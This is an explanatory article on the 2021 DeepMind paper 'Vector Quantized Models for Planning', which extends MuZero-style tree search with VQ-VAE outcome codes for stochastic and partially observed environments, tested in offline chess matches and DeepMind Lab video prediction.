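# Sherjil Ozair's DeepMind work on planning with vector-quantized models

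## Planning with a learned model, and what MuZero assumed

*Vector Quantized Models for Planning*, by Sherjil Ozair, Yazhe Li and four colleagues at DeepMind, appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2021. Ozair and Li contributed equally, and Ozair also belonged to Mila, the AI institute in Montreal. The paper is about planning, which means choosing an action by first working out what it would lead to. The strongest planning programs of the time played chess and Go at a superhuman level, but they relied on each action having one predictable result. Ozair and colleagues wanted to plan this way in stochastic environments, where the same action in the same situation can have different results, and under partial observability, where the agent sees only part of its environment. They proposed learning a small set of discrete codes for what the environment may do next, and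 searching over those codes as well as the agent's own actions.

The work is in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards how to act. Model-free methods learn a policy (which action to take) or a value function (how much future reward to expect) directly from experience. Model-based methods first learn a model that predicts what actions will lead to, and then use it to choose actions. Around 2019, neither approach was best at everything. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) pointed out that model-free methods led on Atari video games but were far behind in chess and Go, which demand precise lookahead. The paper's algorithm, MuZero, did well at both kinds of game. The 2021 paper starts from MuZero, and the two papers share an author, Ioannis Antonoglou.

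### How the tree search works

MuZero plans by Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). Chess has too many continuations for a program to examine them all, so MCTS builds a tree of possible futures and spends most of its computation on the promising branches. The root is the current situation, each edge is an action, and the node it leads to is the situation that follows. One pass through the tree, called a simulation, has three stages.

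The first is selection. Starting from the root, the search walks down the tree, and at every node s it takes the action a with the largest value of

Q(s,a) + P(a|s) · U(s,a)

Here Q(s,a) is the average result of the earlier simulations that took action a from s. P(a|s) is a prior: the probability that a neural network gives to the action before any searching. U(s,a) is an exploration bonus,

U(s,a) = √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)) × (c₁ + log((N(s) + c₂ + 1) / c₂))

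where N(s) counts the visits to the node and N(s,a) counts how many of them went on to a. MuZero sets c₁ to 1.25 and c₂ to 19,652, so the logarithm hardly matters until a node has thousands of visits.

For example, suppose a node has 100 visits. An action with a prior of 0.5 and 49 visits gets a bonus of about 0.13, while an untried action with a prior of only 0.02 gets about 0.25. The search will therefore try the second action unless the first action's average result is better by more than the difference, roughly 0.13. After one visit, the second action's bonus halves, and it needs good results to be visited again.

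When the walk reaches the edge of the tree, the search expands the tree by adding a new node. The network supplies a value for the node and a prior for each action that could follow. MuZero uses this learned value in place of the one that older versions of MCTS got by playing random moves to the end of the game.

In the backup stage, the search passes the result back up the path and updates each edge's running average, Q, to (N · Q + result) / (N + 1). MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. It then picks a real action based on how often the search visited each one at the root.

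### From a perfect simulator to a learned model

To search a tree, a program has to know what each action leads to. AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, had a perfect simulator for this, the rules of the game. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that AlphaZero used these rules to compute the position after each move in the tree, to rule out illegal moves, and to recognise the end of the game. This works for chess, but not for weather or a robot in a kitchen, where no perfect simulator is available.

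MuZero learns a model to use in place of a simulator, with three connected parts. A representation function turns the observations so far into a hidden state, which is a block of numbers. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a hypothetical action and returns the next hidden state and the immediate reward. A prediction function computes a policy and a value from any hidden state. The search then runs as in AlphaZero, with hidden states in place of board positions.

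MuZero's model predicts only policy, value and reward. Its hidden states don't have to contain enough information to reconstruct the board or screen, or match the true state of the game. This saves a lot of work, because most of what is on an Atari screen doesn't affect the score. During training, the network unrolls its model for five steps along recorded play, and training adjusts all three parts of the network together. The targets are the actual rewards, the moves the search preferred, and a value computed from the later course of the game. MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules, and it beat the best earlier model-free agent on 42 of 57 Atari games.

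Ozair and colleagues name four assumptions that remain in this design:

1. The environment is deterministic, so an action in a given situation has exactly one outcome.
2. The agent has full access to the state.
3. The search runs over the real actions of the agent or agents. The paper's own encoding of chess already has 8 × 8 × 73 = 4,672 of them, and an environment with a complex action space could have millions.
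4. The search takes place at every step of interaction, which may be needlessly fine-grained.

MuZero's designers wrote that their dynamics function was deterministic, left stochastic transitions for future work, and noted that the method did not directly address games of imperfect information such as poker. All four assumptions hold in chess, provided the program can treat the opponent's moves as actions in its search tree.

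### Why one outcome per action is not enough

Suppose an agent makes a move and the environment replies with A or B with equal probability. The agent should attack after A and defend after B. The correct choice scores +1 and the wrong one −1. If the agent commits to attacking before it sees the reply, its expected score is ½(+1) + ½(−1) = 0. Committing to defence or tossing a coin also gives an expected score of 0. If the agent waits for the reply and then chooses correctly, it always scores +1.

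A deterministic model can represent only the fixed plan. MuZero's dynamics function computes a single next hidden state from a state and an action, so the search tree has one node after the first move. That node has to represent both replies, A and B, so the search selects the same next action for either one.

In actual play, MuZero runs a new search at every step, so the agent would see the real reply before it had to answer. But it could still choose the wrong first move. If another first move led to a certain +0.5, a planner that scored the uncertain line at 0 would take the 0.5 and pass up a line worth 1.

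That assumes the model values fixed plans accurately, but a model that learns from recorded play can overvalue them. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) shows this with an example called FuzzyBear. An agent walks into a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly, with equal probability. Hugging the teddy bear scores 1, hugging the grizzly scores −0.5, and running away scores 0. The fixed plan "visit the forest, then hug" is therefore worth 0.25, while the best plan that waits to see the bear is worth 0.5. Suppose a model is trained on the records of an agent that mostly hugged teddy bears and ran from grizzlies. Hugs nearly always went well in those records, so the model learns to value "visit, then hug" at close to 1, as if choosing to hug made the bear a teddy bear. If the agent can also stay at home for a reward of 0.6,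 it will wrongly choose the forest, where even the best plan is worth only 0.5.

In tests by Rezende and colleagues, MuZero nevertheless coped surprisingly well with such problems. They traced this partly to the value estimate after a single action, which is correct because no unseen event has yet influenced a later choice. The learned policy can also steer the search away from the bad branch. But with more simulations, the one correct estimate becomes a smaller share of the average, so the protection weakens. More search can then make the agent perform worse, as the 2021 chess experiments found for a MuZero that could not see its opponent's moves.

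### Turning outcomes into a short list

A tree with a separate node for each reply would solve the attack-or-defend problem. A chess program could list the replies, but an agent that looks at camera images has far too many possible next images to list, so its search needs a way to reduce them to a manageable set.

Ozair and colleagues chose the vector-quantized variational autoencoder, or VQ-VAE, which van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017) introduced in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*. Van den Oord and Vinyals also co-wrote the 2021 paper. An encoder network turns an input x, such as an image, into a vector z(x). The system then replaces z(x) with the nearest entry e in a codebook, a learned list of K vectors, and a decoder network tries to reconstruct x from e alone. Since the codebook is fixed after training, the decoder needs only the entry's position in the list, which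 takes nine bits when K = 512. A larger input gets a grid of such codes. With a 32 × 32 grid, the 2017 system stored 128 × 128 colour images in about one forty-third of the original bits, and the reconstructions looked only slightly blurrier than the originals.

Training minimises a sum of three terms:

reconstruction error + ‖sg(z(x)) − e‖² + β‖z(x) − sg(e)‖²

The symbol sg, for "stop gradient", means training treats the quantity inside as a constant. The middle term therefore moves only the codebook entry towards the encoder's output, while the last term, the commitment loss, moves only the encoder's output towards the entry. Without the commitment loss, the encoder's outputs could keep growing faster than the codebook could follow. Van den Oord and colleagues set β to 0.25 and found that values from 0.1 to 2.0 gave similar results. The 2021 paper drops the middle term and updates each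 entry as a moving average of the vectors assigned to it.

Neural networks learn by following gradients, but the lookup that picks the nearest entry has no useful gradient, because a small change in z(x) either changes nothing or switches the result abruptly to another entry. The usual remedy is the straight-through gradient, which copies the gradient at the decoder's input back to the encoder's output as if the lookup were not there. *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) describes the resulting estimates as biased but effective.

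Van den Oord and colleagues already thought that discrete codes would suit planning. Their example was "if it rains, I will use an umbrella", a plan in which the action depends on the outcome. A finite set of codes also makes search fast. *Vector-Quantized World Model* (2026) describes a robot planner that searches a graph of quantized states and plans about five minutes of movement in under a second on one graphics card.

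### Learning from recordings

Ozair and colleagues tested their method in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent trains on a fixed set of recorded behaviour, with no new interaction. They used recordings of humans playing chess and of another agent moving through a 3D maze. The original MuZero kept playing with its latest network and learned from the results, so it could discover in later games that its model had overrated a line of play. An offline agent can't correct its model this way because it plays no new games during training.

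How much this matters depends on how accurate a learned model is outside its training data. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained dozens of MuZero agents on three deterministic tasks: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and playing Atari Breakout. The model's value predictions got worse the further a policy departed from the one that had gathered the data. The prior P(a|s) reduced the problem by keeping the search near actions for which the model was accurate. These agents all learned online, so applying the finding to recorded data is an inference, but the offline case is, if anything, likely to be harder. A planner that learns from human chess games is probably most reliable in positions and lines that humans play.

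Offline learning also limits the ways to fix the FuzzyBear problem. Rezende and colleagues fixed their model by giving it an extra variable, such as the action the agent had intended before random exploration altered it. Somebody has to record that variable while the agent is acting, and a database of old chess games doesn't contain it. Ozair and colleagues extract their codes from the observations afterwards, so their method works with ordinary recordings.

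### An earlier combination of the same parts

Ozair and his coauthors describe a 2020 Atari agent by Danijar Hafner and others as perhaps the work most similar to their own. That agent also learned discrete codes, but it used its model to generate synthetic training data rather than to plan. *Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conditional Autoregressive Models*, a 2018 workshop paper by Hansen, Kastner and colleagues, is a closer precedent for the search because it combined a VQ-VAE with MCTS. The 2021 paper does not include it in its reference list.

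They used a small task in which an agent moves in eight directions across a 48 × 48 pixel world, chasing a moving goal and avoiding obstacles that cross in lanes. Reaching the goal scores +20 and hitting an obstacle scores −20. The VQ-VAE compresses each frame into a 6 × 6 grid of codes, a second network predicts the next grid from recent ones, and MCTS tries 100 action sequences against the predicted frames before each move. The agent did nearly as well as one that planned with the true future. An agent that moved at random reached the goal once in 100 episodes when it was twice as fast as the goal, and never when they moved at the same speed.

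The codes in this system describe whole frames, and the tree branches only over the agent's own moves. To allow for uncertainty, Hansen and colleagues drew five or ten predictions of each frame and merged them into one that kept every obstacle appearing in any of them. They could also reuse the same predicted frames for all 100 action sequences, because the obstacles moved in the same way whatever the agent did. This reuse made the method practical, since each predicted frame took about 0.4 seconds. In chess, by contrast, the opponent's reply depends on the agent's move, so a planner has to predict replies separately along each branch.

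## How the method represents and searches uncertain outcomes

In the VQ-VAE of van den Oord and colleagues, the codes describe a whole image. Ozair and colleagues use a code to describe only the part of the next observation that the past and the agent's action don't determine. The planner can then branch over actions and codes in turn. Ozair and colleagues first train a network called the state VQ-VAE, which produces the codes, and then a transition model, which predicts them.

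### A code for what the past leaves open

Write s_t for the observation at time t and a_t for the action that follows it. The encoder takes in everything up to and including the next observation, and outputs a code:

k_{t+1} = f_enc(s_1 … s_{t+1}, a_1 … a_t)

The decoder has to reconstruct the next observation from the past and the code:

ŝ_{t+1} = f_dec(s_1 … s_t, a_1 … a_t, k_{t+1})

The encoder has one input that the decoder lacks, s_{t+1}, so the code has to carry any information about s_{t+1} that the decoder can't infer from the past.

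In the paper's single-player version of chess, the agent sees the board, makes a move, and next sees the board after the opponent has replied. The old board and the agent's move determine the position the opponent faced, so the code only has to identify the reply. The same code could stand for a knight capture in one position and castling in another, because the decoder uses the position as well as the code.

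The chess version trains on pairs of consecutive boards rather than long histories. The encoder averages its features over the whole board before the codebook lookup, which gives one code per step instead of a grid of codes. The decoder then predicts which piece, if any, is on each square.

The training loss is the ordinary VQ-VAE loss, reconstruction error plus commitment loss. It doesn't penalize a code for repeating information the decoder already has, and only the limited number of codes discourages this. If the codebook is larger than necessary, two codes could represent the same outcome. The planner would still work, but it would split its simulations between duplicate branches.

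This stage also requires the state VQ-VAE to reconstruct the entire next observation, which MuZero doesn't have to do. That is a minor drawback in chess, where any piece might matter. With camera images, the codes could record the texture of a wall and miss a small object that decides the outcome, since reconstruction error doesn't weight pixels by their importance. But the planner needs only the codes when it searches, so it never has to run the decoder. Ozair and colleagues rejected earlier video-prediction models for planning because reconstructing each observation would make the search prohibitively slow.

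### The transition model and its loss

After the first stage, the encoder can label every step of the recorded games with a code. A stretch of play becomes an alternating sequence

s, a⁰, k¹, a¹, k², … , aᴹ⁻¹, kᴹ

which the paper calls a planning path. The transition model starts from s and takes in the actions and codes one at a time, updating a hidden state h after each. In chess it uses one network to update h after an action and another, deeper one to update it after a code.

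After a code, the agent moves next, and the model predicts a policy π over actions. After an action, the environment moves next, and the model predicts a distribution τ over codes. The model also predicts value and reward at both kinds of step. The value after a code estimates how good the new situation is. The value after an action estimates how good that action is before its outcome is known, so it should average over the possible outcomes.

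The loss has four terms. CE stands for cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to what actually happened. It is about 0.7 when that probability is one half and 2.3 when it is one tenth.

- **Actions:** (1/M) Σ CE(aᵐ, π(h²ᵐ)), for m from 0 to M−1. The model should predict the recorded action.
- **Codes:** (1/M) Σ CE(kᵐ, τ(h²ᵐ⁻¹)), for m from 1 to M. After each action, it should predict the code that the encoder assigned to the real outcome.
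- **Value:** (α/2M) Σ Lᵛ(target, v(hᵐ)), for m from 0 to 2M. In chess the target is the final result of the game.
- **Reward:** (β/2M) Σ Lʳ(actual reward, r(hᵐ)), over the same steps. The chess model leaves this out.

The constants α and β set the weight of the value and reward terms.

Ozair and colleagues describe the code term as the main difference from MuZero's loss, but the action term also differs. In the original MuZero, Schrittwieser and colleagues took the policy's targets from the search, so better search produced a better policy, which then guided the next search. In the 2021 paper, the target is the recorded move, so the policy imitates human players and search can improve on it only during play. The paper's MuZero baseline also trains on recorded moves, so this choice doesn't favour either method in the chess comparison.

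MuZero also trains all its parts together, whereas this method fixes the codes in the first stage, before the transition model starts to learn. If two outcomes look alike but differ greatly in value, the value loss can't later separate their codes. Ozair and colleagues call training the whole model together a promising direction for future research. DeepMind's next algorithm in this line, Stochastic MuZero, trains its parts together, as Schrittwieser (2022) explains in *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model*.

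### How large a codebook

A larger codebook can distinguish more outcomes but gives the search more branches. A smaller one loses detail, though Ozair and colleagues suggest that its codes might be more abstract.

Losing detail can make a prediction wrong as well as imprecise. If the teddy bear and the grizzly share a code in the FuzzyBear example, the node after that code represents both. Because the recorded hugs still occur with teddy bears, the model will again learn that hugging is nearly always safe. To avoid this error, the codes must at least separate outcomes to which the recorded agent reacted differently.

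Extra branches reduce search depth, as Rezende and colleagues pointed out about chance nodes in general. A tree with three branches at every node needs 363 nodes to fill its first five levels. Those levels cover five of the agent's actions if every level is an action, but only three if actions alternate with codes. In chess this is no disadvantage compared with two-player MuZero, which also has to use every other level for the opponent's moves.

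The paper gives two different codebook sizes for chess. The main text describes two codebooks of 128 codes each. The model takes one code from each, which makes 128 × 128 = 16,384 combinations. The appendix gives two codebooks of 64 codes each, or 4,096 combinations. The code vectors also differ in length (64 numbers in the main text, 256 in the appendix), so the discrepancy looks more like two versions of the model than a single typo. The paper doesn't make clear which version played the reported games.

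Either size should be enough to represent the replies, since a chess position usually offers a few dozen legal moves and the decoder is given the position. But both allow far too many combinations for the search to try them all. Even the largest search in the chess tests, at 1,200 simulations per move, could visit only a fraction of them below a single action. The method therefore depends on τ giving most of the probability to a few codes. The main text refers to a comparison of reconstruction quality at different codebook sizes in the supplementary material, but the preprint's appendix doesn't contain one, so the trade-off is argued but not measured.

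The model for DeepMind Lab, a 3D maze environment, uses 32 codes per time step, each from its own codebook of 512, which allows 512³² (about 5 × 10⁸⁶) combinations. Ozair and colleagues sampled from this model to generate video, but did not report using it for tree search. Stochastic MuZero, by contrast, used a single codebook of 32 codes in all its experiments, according to *Pseudocode for Stochastic MuZero* (Mononofu, 2022).

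### Choosing a code during search

At an action node, the search uses MuZero's selection rule. At a chance node, which the paper calls a stochastic node, it selects the code k with the largest value of

Q̂(s,k) + P(k|s) · U(s,k)

P(k|s) is the probability that τ gives to the code. U is MuZero's exploration bonus, with visits to codes in place of visits to actions. Q̂ depends on what the designer assumes about the environment:

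- **Cooperative:** Q̂ = +Q. The search favours outcomes that are good for the agent.
- **Neutral:** Q̂ = 0. It ignores how good an outcome is and follows the probabilities.
- **Adversarial:** Q̂ = −Q. It favours outcomes that are bad for the agent. The paper also calls this the worst case.

In the neutral setting, the search picks the code with the largest p / (N + 1), where p is the code's probability and N is the number of times the search has already picked it. The factors in U that depend on the total number of visits are the same for every code at the node, so they don't affect the choice.

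Suppose action A can lead to three codes, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Each code's score starts at its probability, so the search picks the first code on the first visit. That code's score then drops to 0.3, equal to the second code's. After ten visits, the search has picked the codes six, three and one times, in exact proportion to their probabilities.

Now let the three outcomes be worth 0.5, 0.4 and −1 to the agent. The expected value of A is

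0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.32

Action B always gives 0.1. The table shows how ten visits to A would turn out in each setting, using MuZero's constants, if the search tries the most likely code first and unvisited codes start with a value of 0.

| Setting | Visits to the three codes | Average value of A | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 8, 2, 0 | 0.48 | A |
| Neutral | 6, 3, 1 | 0.32 | A |
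| Adversarial | 1, 1, 8 | −0.71 | B |

With more visits, the adversarial average approaches −1, as if the environment always produced the worst outcome. The probabilities still matter early in the search because they determine how soon it first tries each code. A disastrous reply to which τ assigns a near-zero probability may get no visits in a small search.

A simpler way to implement the neutral setting is to draw codes at random according to their probabilities, as Stochastic MuZero later did, but Ozair and colleagues found that their rule worked better in practice. They call it quasi-random sampling, and in a simulation with 64 outcomes its visit counts matched the true probabilities more closely than random draws did. This could matter in a small search. In the example above, the third code has about a 7% chance of coming up three or more times in ten random draws, which would bring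 the average for A below 0.1, so that the search wrongly ranks B above A. The drawback of the rule is that it selects rare outcomes late. If one code has a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, the search doesn't try the second until it has visited the node about a hundred times.

Neutral search also addresses the problem that Rezende and colleagues described. They write the correct value of a first action as

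Σ_z p(z) Σ_a ψ(a|z) · V(z,a)

where z is the outcome, p(z) its probability, ψ the agent's policy for the next action a, and V the value that follows. The choice of a comes inside the sum over z, so the agent may choose differently after each outcome. The tree has the same structure, because each code leads to its own action node. In the attack-or-defend example, the search can attack below code A and defend below code B, and give the first move its true value of 1.

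The adversarial setting suits chess, where the opponent wants the agent to lose. In effect, it makes the same assumption about the opponent as two-player MuZero, without listing the opponent's moves. It would be a poor choice for weather, since the planner would treat a storm with a one-in-ten chance as almost certain. Some environments fit none of the three settings. In backgammon modeled from one player's side, a single code would have to cover both the opponent's dice roll and move. An adversarial search would then assume the opponent chooses the dice, while a neutral one would treat the opponent's deliberate move as random.

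### VQHybrid, VQPure and VQJumpy

VQHybrid is the scheme described so far, in which real actions alternate with codes. It removes MuZero's assumption that each action has one outcome. It is also meant to remove the assumption that the agent has full access to the state, because a code can stand for anything that comes into view. An agent that opens a door in a maze has the same planning problem whether chance decides what is behind it or the contents were there all along.

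VQPure searches over real actions only at the root of the tree, because the agent has to carry one out, and uses codes at every deeper level. It needs a state VQ-VAE with two sets of codes, one for the environment's behaviour and one for the agent's own actions. The number of branches below the root depends on the codebook rather than the environment's list of actions. An environment with millions of actions would still be a problem at the root, because the search there still uses real actions.

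The chess experiments tested both VQPure and VQHybrid. VQPure's transition model trained for 400,000 steps, twice as many as VQHybrid's. The search treated a line as finished once the same code had occurred ten times in a row. Chess is a weak test of the scheme's main advantage because its 4,672 encoded moves are already a manageable number. *Efficient Planning in a Compact Latent Action Space* (2022) later took up the idea of planning over learned action codes.

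VQJumpy would search several steps of interaction at a time instead of one. Its state VQ-VAE would predict the observation m steps ahead, s_{t+m}, instead of the next one, s_{t+1}. Each code would then represent what happens over all m steps, so a tree of the same depth would reach further into the future. However, the agent could not plan a change of course within those steps. Ozair and colleagues did not test VQJumpy, and wrote that both it and VQPure "remain largely unexplored".

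| Scheme | What the tree branches over | MuZero assumption it targets | Tested in chess? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQHybrid | Real actions and outcome codes in turn | One outcome per action; full access to the state | Yes |
| VQPure | One real action, then codes only | Search over real actions | Yes |
| VQJumpy | Codes that each span several steps | Search at every step | No |

The robot planner in *Vector-Quantized World Model* partly resembles both of the less explored schemes, because it searches over quantized actions and plans at a slower rate than the robot moves. A separate controller uses camera images to steer the robot from one planned state to the next. The controller can correct small errors that the planner did not predict, which partly answers the objection to long steps.

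### DreamerV2 and the other use of discrete codes

Ozair and colleagues considered DreamerV2, introduced in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020), the Atari agent most similar to their own. Its model also represents each moment partly by discrete variables. One network infers their values from the history and the current image, while another predicts them from the history alone. A term in the loss penalizes the difference between the two distributions, which discourages the variables from carrying information that the history can't predict. The state VQ-VAE has no such term and limits information only by the size of its codebook. DreamerV2 also trains all parts of its model together, while the 2021 method trains in two stages.

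The larger difference is that DreamerV2 uses its model to generate experience for training. Starting from situations in its recorded play, the model produces imaginary sequences of 15 steps, with 2,500 running in parallel on one graphics card. An actor network learns from these sequences which actions to choose, and a critic network learns to predict the rewards that will follow. When DreamerV2 plays the real game, the actor chooses each action directly, without search.

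DreamerV2 samples one outcome per step in each imaginary sequence, so the actor meets different outcomes in different sequences, and training averages over them. DreamerV2 therefore never has to list the possible codes, and their number can be huge. Training also takes little compute. Hafner and colleagues trained DreamerV2 on a single graphics card and reached human-level performance on a benchmark of 55 Atari games. They estimated that one MuZero agent would need over two months on such hardware.

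Tree search runs when the agent chooses a move, starting from its exact current position. This takes a lot of computation at every move, but it is valuable in a game like chess, where one precise reply can decide the result. Tree search also lets the designer change the assumption about the environment after training. Switching from neutral to adversarial planning only requires changing Q̂ from 0 to −Q in the search, with the same trained model. DreamerV2's actor would need new training for an adversarial environment because it learned from outcomes drawn at their predicted probabilities.

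## What the chess matches and the video predictions showed

Ozair and colleagues tested how well their method plans by having agents play chess matches. In DeepMind Lab, the model only generated video, so those results measure how well it predicts.

### The chess matches

The agents learned from about 3.5 million recorded games between humans. Of these, 2.5 million came from the Million Base collection. Another 960,000 came from the Free Internet Chess Server and were between players rated above 2000, the level of strong amateurs.

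Ozair and colleagues trained MuZero on two versions of chess. In the two-player version, it observed both sides' moves and searched over them. In the single-player version, it observed only its own moves and the boards that followed. VQHybrid and VQPure learned under the same restriction as single-player MuZero.

The main opponent was Stockfish 10, a conventional chess engine, which ran on 44 processor threads and took 15 seconds per move. The tests used its skill levels 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20, the maximum. The other opponents were MuZero and two simpler agents built from MuZero's network. The imitation agent plays the move that a human would most likely make, according to the network. The Q-value agent looks one move ahead with the learned model and picks the move with the highest value.

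Each evaluation consisted of 200 games, half with each colour, and the agents ran between 1 and 1,200 simulations per move. In matches between agents, they sampled their first 30 moves in proportion to the visit counts, because always playing the most-visited move would make them repeat the same game.

| Agent | Sees the opponent's moves as actions? | What its search assumes about replies | Strength against Stockfish |
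|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player MuZero | Yes | The opponent wants to win | The standard for comparison |
| Single-player MuZero | No | Each move has one outcome | Far below two-player MuZero |
| VQHybrid and VQPure, adversarial | No | The worst reply for the agent | Level with two-player MuZero |
| VQHybrid and VQPure, neutral | No | Replies follow their predicted probabilities | Below the adversarial versions |

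Ozair and colleagues write that MuZero's performance "drops catastrophically" in single-player chess. More simulations made it play worse. The neutral agents gained nothing from more search, but the paper doesn't report a similar decline for them. In direct matches, VQHybrid and two-player MuZero won about equally often, and both did about equally well against the imitation agent. The paper presents the win and draw rates as bar charts, without a table of exact figures.

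The new method has an extra training stage, so it might have done better only because it used more computation. To check this, Ozair and colleagues trained both versions of MuZero for 600,000 steps instead of 200,000. Two-player MuZero improved slightly, but single-player MuZero did not, and with 1,200 simulations its win rate fell at every Stockfish level. The new model is also larger, with an additional 30-layer network for processing codes, and longer training doesn't control for that. But two-player MuZero played well without that network, so a lack of capacity probably doesn't explain the single-player result.

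### Why more search may have hurt single-player MuZero

Ozair and colleagues attribute the decline to the model's failure to account for the opponent's unseen replies. This can happen, for example, through the fixed-plan problem, which makes the search undervalue lines where the right move depends on the reply.

Another possible cause, which the chess experiments didn't test, is the confounding that Rezende and colleagues described. In recorded games, a player's later move can reveal what the opponent did. In one beginner's trap, for example, White's queen and bishop attack the pawn beside Black's king. White captures the pawn with checkmate if Black overlooks the threat, but usually plays something else if Black defends. The capture therefore appears in the records mostly after an oversight, and a model given only White's moves learns to predict a win when White attacks and then captures.

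Suppose Black overlooks the threat in 10% of games. White captures in 90% of those games, and also captures by mistake in 1% of the games where Black has defended. The share of recorded captures that follow an oversight is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.91

If the capture wins (+1) after an oversight and loses (−1) otherwise, the model learns a value of about 0.91 − 0.09 = 0.82 for the sequence. An agent that committed to the capture in advance would average 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. A deeper search examines more sequences of this kind, so it is more likely to find one that the model badly overvalues.

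Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate the same error with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. A model that learns from an expert who always opens the right box will predict a prize with certainty even when it picks a box at random. Telling the model where the prize is before it chooses removes the error. VQHybrid's codes remove the error in chess in the same way, because the model receives a code for Black's reply before White's next move, while two-player MuZero receives the reply itself.

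Some evidence fits this explanation. Rezende and colleagues generated 500 random policies for the FuzzyBear problem and worked out what a model would learn from each. When the model had no information about which bear the agent had met, it became more overoptimistic as the recorded policy improved. Good chess players adapt their moves to the opponent's replies, so their games might mislead a model in the same way. Rezende and colleagues also trained models on recordings of one fixed agent playing a small version of Pac-Man. Tree search earned visibly less reward with the confounded model than with the corrected one.

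The result of the longer training run also fits this explanation, because a model that matches the records more closely learns the misleading association more accurately. Simple overfitting could also have lowered the win rate, but two-player MuZero improved slightly with the same extra training.

A rival explanation is that errors build up during search. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with a Learned Model*, tested an offline version of MuZero on a simple catching game. While recording the training data, they replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones. MuZero scored 0.98 without this noise and 0.40 when it affected half the actions, although the noisy runs varied widely. An algorithm that looked only one step ahead still scored 0.92 with the same noise. In a separate test, deep search hurt MuZero even with many simulations, and limiting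 the depth largely fixed the problem. Liu and colleagues concluded that the model's errors compound as the search moves away from situations in the data.

Compounding error should affect two-player MuZero as well, but Ozair and colleagues report a decline only for the single-player version. It is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although it could be worse for a model that doesn't know the opponent's replies. The decline isn't inherent in MuZero's search either. When Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the original MuZero up to ten seconds per move in Go, about a hundred times its search time in training, it still played about as well as a program that searched with the exact rules.

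Comparing the search's value estimates with the game results would help distinguish these explanations, because the fixed-plan problem makes the estimates too low, while confounding like that in the trap example makes them too high. The paper doesn't report this comparison.

### What the chess result depends on

VQHybrid and VQPure matched two-player MuZero in chess only when their search assumed a hostile opponent. Two-player MuZero makes the same assumption, so the comparison is fair. The neutral versions of VQHybrid and VQPure used vector-quantized codes without this assumption, while the adversarial versions used both. Single-player MuZero cannot represent a hostile reply, so the gap between it and the adversarial versions reflects both the codes and the assumption.

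Ozair and colleagues attribute the neutral agents' weaker play to the training data. Their model predicts how humans of widely varying strength would reply, but Stockfish plays differently, especially at high skill levels. Suppose a trap wins if the opponent misses the right reply and loses otherwise, and 80% of the humans in the data would miss it. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, neutral search's estimate of the trap's value approaches 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 as simulations increase. The true value against a strong engine is close to −1, because the engine finds the reply.

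If this is right, neutral search might do well against humans like those in the data. Playing it against the imitation agent would have been a convenient test, but the paper reports such matches only for MuZero and the adversarial VQHybrid.

In other environments, the designer may not know which assumption to make. *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) discusses planners for self-driving cars that choose an action because one possible outcome has a very high return, as if the car could also choose the outcome. This is the opposite of the mistake made by a needlessly adversarial search.

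Single-player chess also tests only one kind of uncertainty. The agent can't list the opponent's replies, but it sees the whole board after each one, and nothing in the game is random. The matches don't show how well the codes handle pure chance or states that stay partly hidden. DeepMind later tested an algorithm on 2048 and backgammon, which do involve chance, in *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model*.

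The MuZero in these matches was also much weaker than the original, which learned from its own games and trained on a million batches of 2,048 examples, rather than 200,000 batches of the same size. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero, which the original MuZero matched at chess, learned from 44 million games against itself, nearly 13 times the number of human games in the 2021 data. Ozair and colleagues describe their agent as competitive with Stockfish at level 15, which is below the engine's full strength. Their results show that the new method can match MuZero when both learn from human games, but not whether it could reach superhuman strength.

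A stronger offline MuZero also existed by April 2021. In *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues (2021) repeatedly searched from recorded situations with the latest model and trained the policy on the actions that ranked highest in the search. On 46 Atari games, this method achieved a median normalised score of 265%. A version that learned to imitate the recorded actions and searched only while playing scored 170%. The chess baseline is closer to the imitating version. The stronger training method might have improved two-player MuZero, but it could probably have helped VQHybrid too.

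The number of games limits how precisely the matches can establish equality. For a win rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error over 200 games is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.07

or about 7 percentage points either way. When two agents each play 200 games against Stockfish, the margin on the difference between their win rates is about 10 points. Near equality, that corresponds to roughly 70 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. VQHybrid could therefore be somewhat stronger or weaker than two-player MuZero. The margin also leaves out variation between training runs, and the paper doesn't report repeated runs. The collapse of single-player MuZero is much harder to put down to chance, since it was large and persisted with longer training.

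### Predicting video in DeepMind Lab

The DeepMind Lab experiment used a maze that the agent sees in first person. The agent earns a reward for reaching an apple, and the environment then moves it to a random new place. Ozair and colleagues recorded a model-free agent throughout its training, starting with its first random movements. This produced 101,325,000 episodes of 128 steps each, of which they kept 675,500 for testing.

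Camera images needed an extra stage of compression. A frame-level VQ-VAE first turned each image into codes from a codebook of 512. The state VQ-VAE then encoded what was new at each step in 32 further codes, each with 512 options. A Transformer, the type of network behind large language models, learned to predict these codes from the past and the agent's actions. To generate video, the system sampled codes from the Transformer and decoded them into images.

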